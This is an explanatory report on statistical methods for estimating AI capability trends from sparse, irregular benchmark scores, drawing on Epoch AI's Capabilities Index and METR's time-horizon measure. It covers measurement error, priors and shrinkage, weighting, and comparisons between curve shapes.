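# Statistical trend models for AI benchmark progress when releases are irregular and scores are few

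## What the data look like and what a trend model must do

A statistical trend model of AI progress uses AI systems' test scores to estimate how capable the best systems were on any date and how fast they were improving. The data are sparse and uneven because companies release systems at irregular times and testers evaluate only some of them. Every score also has some unknown error. In this report, "system" means the AI and "model" means the statistics, since people in the field use "model" for both.

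### Benchmarks, evaluations and release dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and an evaluation is one system's attempt at one benchmark. In results collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% of a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 91% of the mock AIME and 27% of FrontierMath, a still harder benchmark. GSM8K can hardly separate GPT-5 from a somewhat better system, since both would get nearly everything right. FrontierMath is too hard to separate the systems of 2023, which would all score near zero. Epoch estimates that scores tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years.

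A trend over three years therefore needs a scale that lasts longer than any one benchmark. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates one number per system from many benchmarks, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The number stands for latent capability, an ability that nobody observes directly and that a statistical model infers from the scores. Its units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the size of a point by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

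Not every system has an ECI score. Epoch AI prioritizes testing the leading systems, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. It also excludes systems released before 2023 and those with fewer than four benchmark scores. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo had no ECI score in Epoch's July 2026 data, but two months later it had a score of 126.0. A gap in the data can mean that no company released anything, that nobody had tested the new systems enough, or that the new systems were no better than the old ones.

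Each score should be assigned to the system's release date, regardless of when the testing took place. GPT-4's 1% on the mock AIME, for example, comes from a test dated 2024–2025, at least nine months after GPT-4 came out. Some systems also have more than one possible date. Epoch's records give OpenAI's o3 a release date of 16 April 2025 and a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first announced it. Its predecessor, o1, came out on 17 December 2024. The gap between the two systems is 120 days if o3 is dated by its release and three days if it is dated by its announcement, so using the announcement date makes any rate of progress between them forty times as high.

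### Ten leading systems

The frontier series consists of the systems that set a new best score when released. Nine of the ten systems below belong to it, and o1-preview fell just short of a new best score. All ten scores come from one edition of Epoch's data.

| System | Developer | Released | Days since row above | ECI | Epoch's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | – | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
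| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 74 | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | 135.9 | 132.4–141.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.7 | 140.1–147.9 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 120 | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 103 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
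| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 107 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

Epoch AI published the scores and intervals in July 2026 with a comparison of how long each leader stayed on top; the day counts are simple arithmetic. The table includes eight of the 17 leaders that Epoch counts after GPT-4 up to June 2026. The remaining row is o1-preview, which beat every earlier system but never led, because OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day and it scored higher, at 136.6. Record-setters are also a biased sample, because a lucky test result helps a system set a record.

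New leaders arrive at very uneven intervals. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later leader in Epoch's full list led for as many as 100. GPT-5.5 Pro arrived 49 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, close to the median lead of roughly seven weeks since GPT-4. Labs kept releasing models during GPT-4's long lead, including Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2-70B and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored between 113 and 120.

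The intervals in the last column matter as much as the scores. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by one point, but GPT-4's interval is 12 points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that some leads end on differences well inside the intervals, so the date on which GPT-4 actually lost the lead is uncertain. All ten intervals also extend further above the score than below it (for GPT-5.5 Pro, 9.0 points above and 2.9 below), so the single "plus or minus" figure used in the simplest trend models is a simplification.

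Published scores can also change because Epoch AI estimates all systems and benchmarks together, so new results for one system can shift the score of another whose own results have not changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in early July that Epoch had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in the previous month and then another 13, and that seven of the latest additions feed into the index. In Epoch AI's 1 September edition, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Re-estimation alone had raised Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, from 161.0 to 162.5, which moved it from just below GPT-5.5 Pro to just above it and gave it the record.

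These shifts are small compared with the 35-point range of the ten rows, but large compared with some of the steps between models. Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 by 1.0 point in the July edition and by 0.3 in the September one. Someone who took GPT-4's score from September and Claude 3 Opus's from July would get a lead of 0.7 points, which matches neither edition.

### Observed score, capability and error

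Nearly every trend model for such data starts from one equation:

**observed score = capability at the release date + measurement error**

In symbols, *y*ᵢ = *c*(*t*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the score of system number *i*, *t*ᵢ its release date, *c*(*t*ᵢ) the capability at that date and *e*ᵢ the error. Only the score and the date are known, so the model has to split each score into capability and error.

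Part of the error in a benchmark score is chance, because an AI system can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Epoch AI therefore runs most systems 16 times on some of its tests and averages the results. In one case the average was 0.55, give or take 0.03. More runs shrink that margin but don't remove differences in how testers set up the test. In the same case, the scores reported elsewhere did not match Epoch's. Epoch attributed the mismatch to evaluation settings, which other testers often do not publish in enough detail to check.

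Capability itself does not climb along a smooth curve either. One developer has an unusually good idea, another has a training run that disappoints, and the best available system ends up ahead of the long-run trend or behind it. This real movement around the trend is process variation, and it gives a second equation:

**capability at the release date = trend at that date + process variation**

GPT-4 shows why the two kinds of deviation need separate names. In its September edition Epoch set aside the "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and drew a straight line through the record-setters among the rest, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 of February 2025. On GPT-4's release date that line stands at about 123. GPT-4 scored 126.2, some three points higher. Perhaps OpenAI really had built a system well ahead of its time, which would be process variation. Or perhaps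 GPT-4's true capability was nearer 123 and the available tests happened to flatter it, which would be measurement error. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 in that edition runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the scores allow either reading. (A third possibility is that a straight line is the wrong shape for those years.)

More testing would reduce measurement error but not process variation. If GPT-4's three-point lead was real rather than a measurement error, anyone using the best available system a month later still had those extra points. A model that mistakes measurement error for process variation will fit a curve that follows the noise in the scores, while one that makes the opposite mistake will smooth out real jumps. With a single score per system, the scatter around a line combines the two, and separating them requires outside information about the size of the measurement errors.

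### Prior and posterior

A model's prior is the set of assumptions it contains about the trend before it uses any scores, such as that the trend is a straight line or that capability rarely moves by ten points in a month. The posterior is the model's estimate, with its uncertainty, after it has used the scores.

The simplest case has one guess and one score. Suppose that in early March 2026, just before the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, a forecaster expects the next record-setter to have a capability of about 154, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. She is unsure, and expresses this as a standard deviation of 4 points. A standard deviation is a measure of typical spread: for the familiar bell-shaped curve, the truth lies within one standard deviation of the guess about two times in three. Then GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.9. Suppose the score's measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. (Both standard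 deviations are invented for the illustration.)

The sensible combination is a weighted average in which the more certain number counts for more. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped and the score's error has nothing to do with the error in the guess, the correct weight for each number is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. That is 1/16 for the guess and 1/4 for the score, or 20% and 80% of the total:

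**posterior estimate = 0.2 × 154 + 0.8 × 157.9 = 157.1**

The posterior's standard deviation is the square root of 1 ÷ (1/16 + 1/4), or about 1.8 points, smaller than that of either the guess or the score alone. The estimate lies most of the way from the guess of 154 up to the score.

If the test is less precise, with a measurement error of 8 points instead of 2, the weights swap to 80% for the guess and 20% for the score. The posterior is then 154.8 with a standard deviation of 3.6, barely different from the forecaster's prior of 154 with a standard deviation of 4. If nobody tests the system, the posterior is the same as the prior.

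A trend model estimates a whole curve, including capability on dates with no scores. For example, no record-setter came out on 1 September 2023, and the nearest scores in the table are from 171 days earlier and 181 days later. How much those two scores affect the estimate for that day depends on how closely the model assumes capability on different dates is related, and this assumption is part of the prior.

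### Three tasks for a trend model

Trend models have three different jobs, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

The level between two scored releases can reasonably be defined in two ways, and it helps to choose one before estimating it. The first is the score of the best available system. GPT-4 was the best system that anyone could use throughout the summer and autumn of 2023, so this level stays flat until the release of Claude 3 Opus. The second is the underlying trend, which keeps rising while developers work on systems they have yet to release. In Epoch's September edition, the straight line is at 126.0 on 3 September 2023, almost exactly GPT-4's score. By 25 February 2024, four days before the release of Claude 3 Opus, the line has reached 129.1, while GPT-4 is still at 126.2.

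A forecast can use scores only from before the date it predicts. Epoch fitted a second line to the record-setting reasoning systems, which begin with o1-mini in September 2024. The latest is Claude Fable 5, from 9 June 2026, when the line is at about 162. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, and Epoch's 90% interval for the next record-setter at that date runs from 166.2 to 176.4. The interval is about 10 points wide, only slightly wider than the 8 points in June, because Epoch assumes the line stays straight. Its calculation allows for errors in the scores and for systems that scatter around the line, but not for a bend in the line.

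Most public claims about AI progress concern the slope, the rate at which scores improve. Epoch's figures are 14 points a year for the reasoning systems and 6 for the others. A slope is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them, so the same error changes it more when releases are close together. In the table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 49 days earlier, a pace of 25 points a year. If that gain is off by 2 points either way, which the intervals easily permit, the true pace could be anything from 10 to 40. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out about a year apart, and the pace between them is about 1 point a year. The same 2-point error moves that pace only between −1 and 3.

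The level, unlike the slope, is easier to estimate when scores are close together. No day between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro is more than 25 days from a score, while the middle of the gap after GPT-4 is 176 days from the nearest one. Calculating the slope across all ten rows makes it even less sensitive to score errors. The gain of 35.5 points in 1,136 days is 11.4 points a year, and a 2-point error at either end changes that by about 0.6 points a year. But a single average over three years doesn't show whether the pace changed.

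## How scores are estimated and how sparse testing affects them

The ten scores in the table are estimates from a statistical model, so any error or assumption in that model carries over into a trend fitted to them.

### The equation behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method. Each system has one capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and one equation connects them:

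**expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here S is the logistic function, S(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals one half at *x* = 0. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% at a capability of 140 to 72% at 150. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

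The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at the start, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two systems with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other systems have scores on both sets of benchmarks. Adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch has to fix the capability values of two systems in advance.

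Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by shifting one system's capability until the total misfit grew by 5%, then reporting the size of the shift. These bars show how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but they have no probability attached. Epoch's current version instead uses a Bayesian method, which draws thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch publishes each system's average capability over the draws, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of the drawn values.

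### What goes into the fit

Before fitting the model, Epoch rescales every benchmark to run from 0 to 1. Guessing on a test with four options per question earns 25%, so a raw score of 25% becomes 0 and a raw score of 70% becomes 0.60. Epoch also corrects for known faults in benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath contained errors. The highest achievable score was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.70.

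Many systems have several settings, such as how long they reason before answering. Epoch keeps each system's highest score on each benchmark because it wants to measure the upper end of what the system can do. This slightly favours heavily tested systems, since the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. If four settings are equally good and each result has an error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. A system tested at only one setting has no such bias.

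Epoch AI has tightened its four-score minimum and now requires at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. A system that qualifies keeps its scores outside that range as well. A system with ten near-perfect scores and three in the middle range gets no ECI score. A new release can therefore be missing from the trend because it does not yet have enough scores on hard benchmarks.

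### How few results pull a score towards the centre

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between expected and observed scores. They added a penalty to this sum, proportional to the squared size of the parameters, with a strength of 0.1. A capability estimate far from zero increases the penalty, so the fit produces one only if it reduces the squared gaps by more than it adds to the penalty. A system with few results has few gaps to reduce, so the penalty pulls its estimate more strongly towards zero. A squared penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero.

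A small calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prior for every system is centred on 140 with a standard deviation of 10, and that each benchmark gives a reading of capability with an independent error of 8 points. A new system's readings average 160, however many there are. The same weighted average as in the forecaster's example gives:

| Benchmark results | Weight on the results | Estimated capability | Standard deviation |
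|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 152.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 86% | 157.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 96% | 159.2 | 2.0 |

This reversion to the prior affects the score itself, before any trend is fitted. It also distorts the gap between systems. If the previous leader's readings averaged 155 over 16 benchmarks, its estimate is 154.4. The new system then appears 2.8 points better with four results and 4.8 points better with sixteen. The 2-point increase between the two editions comes entirely from extra testing.

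Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies an explicit version of this correction to real data. The paper measures how fast the price of AI services has fallen at constant capability, and for that purpose Zhu fits a separate capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 systems. One of Zhu's treatments of measurement error moves each estimate towards the average of the systems that entered the price data in the same month. The share of the distance that survives is

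**τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)**

where *s* is the system's own standard error (the standard deviation of its estimate) and τ² is the variance of true capability around that monthly average, which Zhu puts at 0.275. A system with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average. The least certain system, with a standard error of 3.337, keeps 2%. Its corrected score says almost nothing about that system and nearly everything about its contemporaries.

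The choice of centre matters too. Zhu also tries a single average for all systems and a centre that rises linearly over time. With the rising centre, any trend in the corrected scores comes partly from the correction itself.

Epoch's current method does not pull the capability scores of systems with few results toward the middle. Its prior on capability is flat over a very wide range, so these systems get wide intervals instead. Benchmark slopes share a common distribution, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one. The July scores in the table seem to come from the older method. The current Bayesian method fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, so it has no uncertainty, but its interval in the table runs from 147.3 to 156.3. Zhu, citing documentation accessed on 30 August 2026, also describes the index as having bootstrap intervals, which are computed by refitting the model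 to randomly resampled data.

### Floors, ceilings and the number of tests

Scores near 0% and 100% separate systems poorly because the S-curve is almost flat there. The error in capability is roughly the noise in the score divided by the steepness of the curve. The steepness is slope × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expected score, so it shrinks quickly towards either end. The noise shrinks too, because the score of a system that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. But in Epoch's model the noise shrinks only with the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so the error in capability still grows.

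If the noise at mid-scale is 10 percentage points, then with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 50% fixes capability to within about 1.9 ECI points, a score of 95% to within 4.4, and a score of 99% to within 9.6. A score of 1% gives as little information as a score of 99%. Most systems still score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of those benchmarks for this reason.

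The best systems should therefore have the least certain scores. A third-party summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, is more uncertain because most of the benchmarks lie below that system's level.

Zhu found that standard errors were smaller for more capable systems, although Zhu had expected the opposite. The median standard error was 0.187 among the least capable fifth of systems and 0.084 among the most capable fifth. It was also lower for systems released in 2026 (0.097) than for those released in 2024 (0.197). This is because laboratories and leaderboards run more benchmarks on leading systems. Capability alone accounted for 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores per system raised this to 69%.

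But Zhu's equation could hardly have shown a ceiling effect. It converts each score to log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line, and assumes equal noise everywhere on that scale. It therefore treats a score of 99% as being as informative as one of 50%, and the standard errors depend mainly on which benchmarks, and how many, each system was tested on. Zhu's result is good evidence that leading systems get more tests, but weak evidence that their scores are more accurate, particularly when many of those tests are nearly saturated.

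### METR's time horizon

The other common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take skilled people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. A system typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

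**probability of success = S(slope × (log horizon − log task length))**

The form is the same as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of task length as difficulty. When the task length equals the horizon, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so METR reads the time horizon where the curve crosses that level. METR takes difficulty from human working times instead of AI scores. It fits a separate curve for each system, with its own slope, and then fits a line through the horizons of successive systems.

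The curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the leader on this measure in March 2026, crosses 50% at 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR computes the interval by bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts. The upper end is so high because no task is longer than 30 hours. The fitted curve is still at about 37% at that length, as calculated from METR's figures, so few results show how quickly success declines beyond the horizon.

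When there are few results on long tasks, results on short tasks can have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizon. METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

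The same mechanism explains the mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its fit had included a penalty on the square of the slope, which made every curve too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so the results determine the upper part of its curve, and the penalty moved the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of tasks that take 70 minutes. Its horizon is 11.8 hours with a slope of 0.60 and 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.55. Raising the slope from 0.55 to 0.60 therefore cuts the horizon by 19%. METR's estimates for recent systems fell by up to 20%.

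Most tasks lie beyond a weak system's horizon, so the penalty moved the crossing toward shorter tasks. The old fit thus set early horizons too low and recent ones too high, which made growth look somewhat faster. A penalty on capability would have done the opposite by pulling the estimates for early and recent systems closer together. The direction in which a penalty biases a trend therefore depends on what it penalizes.

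METR tested other choices that seemed just as reasonable. Alternative curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave all systems the same slope, which suggests that there are too few results to support a separate slope for each. Excluding the public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering problems. Most of the resulting estimates stay inside the interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

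Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval around an estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated.

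### Errors that systems share

METR timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that four in five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest listed times are also the most likely to have overestimated times, just as record scores tend to be partly luck. If these tasks are shorter than listed, the estimated horizon of every strong system is too long. METR's rough correction lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though it stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The published intervals do not include this error. METR also calculates them separately for each system, so they don't show how correlated the errors are across systems.

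The ECI has the same problem. If the fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty by two points, it also somewhat overestimates the score of every system that took it. Such shared errors affect gaps and averages differently. Suppose two systems each have an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviation of the error in the gap between them is 4.2 points if their errors are independent, but only 1.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Ranking two systems that took the same tests may therefore be easier than it looks from their separate intervals. For the average of ten such systems, the standard deviation of the error is 0.9 points with independent errors but 2.7 with a correlation of 0.8, because averaging doesn't remove the shared part. A trend model that treats the errors as independent will underestimate the uncertainty of the level and may overestimate the uncertainty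 of short-term changes.

Comparisons across several years are harder because old and new systems have few benchmarks in common, so the estimated distance between them depends on the tests that connect the two periods. Zhu used ten such tests and flagged six because they behaved differently for systems released in different years, which can happen when developers train newer systems on the test questions. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the order of the systems hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the distances between them changed more. Under the treatment that pulls scores towards the monthly average, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from about 53% to about 30%.

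A growth rate, like a price index, depends on the distances between systems' scores, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the growth rate is reliable. Still, the average capability of the systems on sale rose by nearly the same amount in both fits, 1.45 and 1.53 standard deviations of the scale. In Zhu's data, the total rise therefore changed less between fits than the distances between individual systems did.

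### One number or four

All of these calculations assume that a single number can describe a system. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend it as the simplest place to start. Their equation predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench. So when a Claude system takes the lead from a Gemini system, the increase in the top score depends partly on how many coding benchmarks are included. Zhu tried to check whether capability has more than one dimension but could not tell, because different benchmarks cover such different systems.

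A four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI is a more direct test. It gives each system separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests, and each benchmark can depend on them in different proportions. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single-ability model does. Some of that advantage comes from differences between people and AI systems rather than among AI systems, because the data also include people at several levels of expertise. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions very hard, while many AI systems show the reverse, and no single scale can fit both patterns.

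Estimating the extra axes also requires more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible pairs have a score, and repeated runs of the same fit produced different axes until the model included two more priors. One ranks the groups of people so that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis. The other assumes that each new release in a product line probably improves on the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between them.

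The second prior builds a mild trend assumption into the scores. Epoch's single-number fit ignores release dates, so any rise in the ECI over time has to come from the test results. In the four-axis version, some of the rise can come from the prior where test results are sparse. The extreme case is the axis for older question-and-answer tests. No leading system has a score on the benchmarks that best define that axis, so the estimates of recent systems' ability on it come from the prior.

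## Trends with a fixed shape

The simplest trend model fixes the formula for the curve in advance and uses the scores only to estimate the numbers in it, called parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its height on some starting date and its slope. The usual way to choose them is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the scores.

### The curves in use

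In these equations *y* is capability, *t* is time, and the other letters are parameters.

| Shape | Equation | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | The same gain every year |
| Broken line | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *k*) | Pace *b* until date *k*, then *b* + *d* |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace changes by the same amount every year |
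| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Progress speeds up if *p* is above 1 and slows if it is below |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*) | The pace grows without limit as date *t*₀ approaches |
| S-curve | *y* = *L* × S(*r*(*t* − *m*)) | Growth speeds up until date *m*, then slows towards a ceiling *L* |

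S is the logistic function from the ECI equation. The date *m* is the S-curve's inflection point, where the curve is steepest and capability is half the ceiling.

The shape also depends on the scale of *y*. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon is an exponential in hours, and an exponential fitted to the logarithm is a double exponential in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's results for 26 systems with a flexible curve that converts human working time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to straight on a log scale except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that looks straight in log hours would bend if the vertical axis showed difficulty.

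### METR's line through time

METR first estimates each system's time horizon from its passes and failures, then fits a line through the horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the second stage as an ordinary least-squares regression:

**log horizon = *a* + *b* × release date**

The horizon doubles whenever its natural logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ *b*. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for systems released between 2019 and early 2025, which gives a slope of 0.00335 per day and a horizon that grows 3.4-fold each year. Their 95% interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to yearly growth of 2.9- to 4.6-fold.

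The endpoints give a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. The line rises more slowly, partly because o3 lies above it.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an error shared by all systems moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope much. The first stage does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not force the horizons onto an exponential path.

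### Weights and clusters

Ordinary least squares treats all scores as equally accurate. Weighted least squares gives each squared gap a weight of one divided by the variance of that score's error, the same rule used in the first section to combine the forecaster's guess with a test result. An unweighted line through the ten ECI scores rises by 12.8 points a year. This figure and the others below for the ten systems are calculated directly from Epoch's July scores. With weights based on the widths of Epoch's intervals, the slope is about 14. GPT-4 causes much of the change. Its score is high for its date, which flattens the line, but it has less effect on the weighted line because its wide interval gives it only a third of GPT-4o's weight.

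Those weights are right only if measurement error causes all the scatter. If capability itself also varies around the trend, the denominator should include the variance from that too. The larger that variance is, the closer the correct weights are to equal. For example, if capability varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points and Epoch's intervals are 90% intervals, GPT-4 gets about 60% of GPT-4o's weight instead of a third.

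For time horizons, the relevant error is proportional. In January, METR (2026) put its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, which has the same width on a log scale whether the horizon is four minutes or four hours. Equal weights were therefore reasonable for the early systems, and Kwa and colleagues found that weighting barely affected their result. Weighting matters more now, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as wide on a log scale as that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A weighted line would give the newer system about a fifth as much weight as the older one.

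An unweighted line also gives every release equal weight, however close together the releases are. Seven of the ten systems in the table came out in the last 19 months of a 37-month period, so the fit depends mostly on those months. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro as five near-identical versions in one week, all scoring 161.3, the slope would rise from 12.8 to 13.5 points a year and its standard error would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, even though the extra versions would add no new information about the trend.

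Epoch AI draws straight lines between successive record scores and fits the trend to one value per day, so that a busy month doesn't count more than a quiet one. But this gives 31% of the total weight to the days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose values depend on just two scores. An error in either score therefore affects the trend more than it would without the interpolation.

### What happens in a gap

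A fixed-shape trend gives an estimate for every date because its formula applies to every date. Scores from 2025 and 2026 affect the estimate for September 2023, when no record-setting model came out, because the same line covers both periods.

As a result, the usual uncertainty band can narrow across a gap in the scores. For a straight line fitted to the ten scores, the standard error of the trend is 2.6 points on GPT-4's release date, 2.1 on 1 September 2023 (the middle of the gap), and 1.6 on Claude 3 Opus's release date. The band narrows steadily because its width depends mainly on the distance from the average release date, in January 2025, and not on whether there are scores nearby.

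That narrow band is correct if the trend really is straight. The scores give some reason for doubt: GPT-4 is 6.7 points above the line, the next three systems are all below it, and most of the rest are close to it. Other shapes fit better:

| Curve through the ten scores | Parameters | Sum of squared gaps | Level on 1 September 2023 | Level on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 107 | 125.1 | 167.8 |
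| Quadratic | 3 | 53 | 126.4 | 177.2 |
| Separate lines before and from o1-preview | 4 | 9 | 126.7 | 170.4 |

The three estimates for the gap are within 1.6 points of each other because there are scores on both sides of it. The forecasts are up to 9.4 points apart. At the start of 2027, the 95% band for the single line runs from about 162 to 174, and the quadratic's forecast lies outside it. Each curve's band covers the uncertainty in its parameters but not the possibility that the curve is the wrong one.

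Resampling the data doesn't test whether the trend's assumed shape is right. In a forecast of when AI systems will reach horizons of a working week, month or year, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) draws random sets of systems 10,000 times and fits a straight line to each. Its bands show how much the choice of systems matters, but not how much the forecast would change if the trend weren't straight. Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks, attempts and systems to estimate when the first system with a one-month horizon would arrive, and got an 80% interval centred on mid-2029 and about two years wide. They attributed most of their real uncertainty to factors that the interval doesn't account for, including future changes in the trend.

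### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

One way to choose a shape is to hide the later scores and see which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other systems, a line with at most one bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, a hyperbola, and a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration.

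Epoch fitted each curve to an early part of the record and measured the curve's errors on later scores, then repeated this after adding one observation at a time to the early part. For the ECI, the first training period ended in June 2024. The main test was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch had chosen beforehand. Epoch repeated the analysis with record-setters only, with the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two kinds of daily series. It also checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of a daily series, changed which curve performed best.

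Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning systems gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch chose the candidates in 2026, when the field knew that reasoning systems had changed the pace of progress. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before o1-preview, had no reason to draw a second line. Cross-validation tests whether parameters fitted to early scores predict later ones, but it can't remove the advantage of choosing a shape after seeing the whole record. Epoch also didn't include a curve with a ceiling, so we can't tell from the comparison whether an S-curve would have done better.

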